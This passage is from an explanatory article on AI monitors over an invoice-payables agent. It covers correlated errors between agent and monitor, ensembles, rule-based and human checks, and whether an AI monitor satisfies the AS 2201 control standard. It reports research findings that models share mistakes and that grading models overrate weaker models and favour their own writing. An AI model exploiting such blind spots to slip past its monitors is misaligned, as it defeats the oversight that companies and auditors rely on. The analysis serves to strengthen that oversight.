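A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means the two checkers miss exactly the same invoices. With p at 10%, the formula becomes 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation between errors | False invoices that both miss | Agent's 100 mistakes that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (1%) | 90 |
| 0.26 | 33 (3.3%) | 67 |
| 0.36 | 42 (4.2%) | 58 |
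| 1 | 100 (10%) | 0 |

The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured. They had 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. For written answers, it was about 0.25. At these correlations, a second model from another family would still catch about two-thirds of the agent's mistakes, rather than nine-tenths.

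Buying the monitor from a different developer is common advice, and in this example it reduces the number of invoices that get past both from 42 to 33. A monitor from the same family that missed only 5% would reduce that number to 29. Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing different families helped only a little. It lowered the correlation, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it did not fall at all with another way of reading the models.

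Better models may also share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more correlated among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Those models are old now, and the figures may not hold for current ones, but the trend is evidence against the hope that progress will make monitors independent.

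Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from its own developer. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred their own writing. A payables agent and its monitor should therefore not run on the same model. KPMG is also concerned about agents that share a model.

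Each measurement used questions with known answers rather than invoices. On invoices, the errors of an agent and its monitor could be more correlated, since the same forged document might fool both, or less correlated if the monitor sees evidence that the agent did not. A company can measure the correlation for its own systems by giving both the same few hundred invoices, including forged ones, and counting how many forgeries each accepts alone and how many both accept.

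### Adding more models

A company might hope to outvote shared errors with a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 models, that gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. The same measure gave 5.8 for human annotators, whose errors overlapped less.

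In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was correct on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote discards a correct answer that only a few models give. If AI reviewers decide by majority vote, they will therefore pass a problem that only one of them detects.

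Payables monitoring does not need a vote, because the company can investigate any invoice that at least one model flags. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. Using more systems also produces more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If three monitors each wrongly flagged a different 5% of the 20,000 invoices, the controller would have 3,000 false alarms, which would take about 250 hours to clear.

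Some errors escape every model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that, in open-ended maths and code, all of them failed together at least 2.5 times as often as the correlation between pairs suggested. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which he had made by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. People struggle with omissions too. A simple rule that flags any month without an invoice from a regular supplier would do better than people or models.

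### A second model, a fixed rule or a person

That rule is an example of a fixed-rule check, ordinary software that applies the same test to every payment.

| | Second AI model | Fixed-rule check | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partial, and weakest if it shares the agent's model | High if the agent cannot change the rule or the data behind it | High at first, but lower if the person reads the agent's reasons or trusts its record |
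| Coverage | Every payment and the documents behind it | Every payment, but only for the errors that someone wrote a rule for | Exceptions and a sample |
| Judgement | Can question whether an invoice is plausible, but may not know the company's conventions | None | Knows the business and can call the supplier, but gets tired |

Fixed rules can outperform AI on the errors they cover. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested ways to check the numbers in research papers that AI agents had drafted. Software that recalculated each number from the raw data caught 11 of the 13 errors that a human checker had identified, while an AI audit agent caught two. The software also flagged 24 correct numbers in the sample. A payables rule could similarly recalculate every invoice total, but it would pass the Harbour Cleaning invoice because that total is correct.

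How a company combines the checks matters as much as which ones it chooses. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of false invoices and the controller misses 30%, independently. If both examine every invoice and either can stop a payment, together they miss 10% × 30%, or 3%. If the controller instead examines only what the monitor flags and decides whether to act, the monitor flags 90% of the false invoices and the controller recognises 70% of those. The company then catches 63% and misses 37%, which is more than either checker would miss alone.

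Many companies will choose that second arrangement, because the controller doesn't have time to examine every invoice. The controller should therefore also check some invoices that the monitor passed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this choice for errors in US food benefits. When people reviewed only the cases that an AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if the AI caught 60% of the errors it could detect, and 21 did if it caught all of them. When people also did ordinary reviews, 25 and 27 jurisdictions met the target. The detection rates are assumed rather than measured, but the combined approach did better at both rates and depended less on the AI.

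A human reviewer adds the most when the AI's verdict does not influence them. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, and that the dangerous case is when a person defers to the AI. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The controller could avoid this by judging the sampled invoices before looking at the monitor's verdicts.

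### Authority and competence

*AS 2201* requires the person who performs a control to have the necessary authority and competence, so an AI monitor could fail the auditor's test even if it caught more errors than a human controller.

On one reading, a monitor can meet the requirement. Auditors already accept automated controls that no person performs. A company can give a monitor practical authority by letting it suspend payments. It can also measure the monitor's competence more directly than most people's, by counting how many of 50 forged invoices it stops. Emett and colleagues give this reading some support. They allow the independent validation of changes to an AI system to be "human or automated", and list multi-model validation among the methods for making AI controls reliable and auditable.

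On the other reading, authority is more than a software permission, because somebody has to decide whether to drop a supplier, challenge the manager who requested the payment, correct the books and explain all this to the auditor. Emett and colleagues want each AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results, and they expect competent staff to find and correct errors. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk* goes further and says that autonomous AI cannot satisfy the requirements of an audit. But it is an opinion piece about auditors, and a company's controls need not meet the standards that apply to its auditor.

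The second reading fits the wording of *AS 2201* better. The comparison with automated controls is also weak, because an AI monitor, like the agent, exercises judgement. Under this reading, a company can still use a monitor by treating it as the source of an exception report and the controller as the person who performs the control. The auditor would then test both, and the controller would need to know what kinds of false invoice the monitor tends to miss. If the monitor cleared every payment and nobody reviewed its work, the company would have to persuade its auditor that "person" in the 2007 standard includes software.
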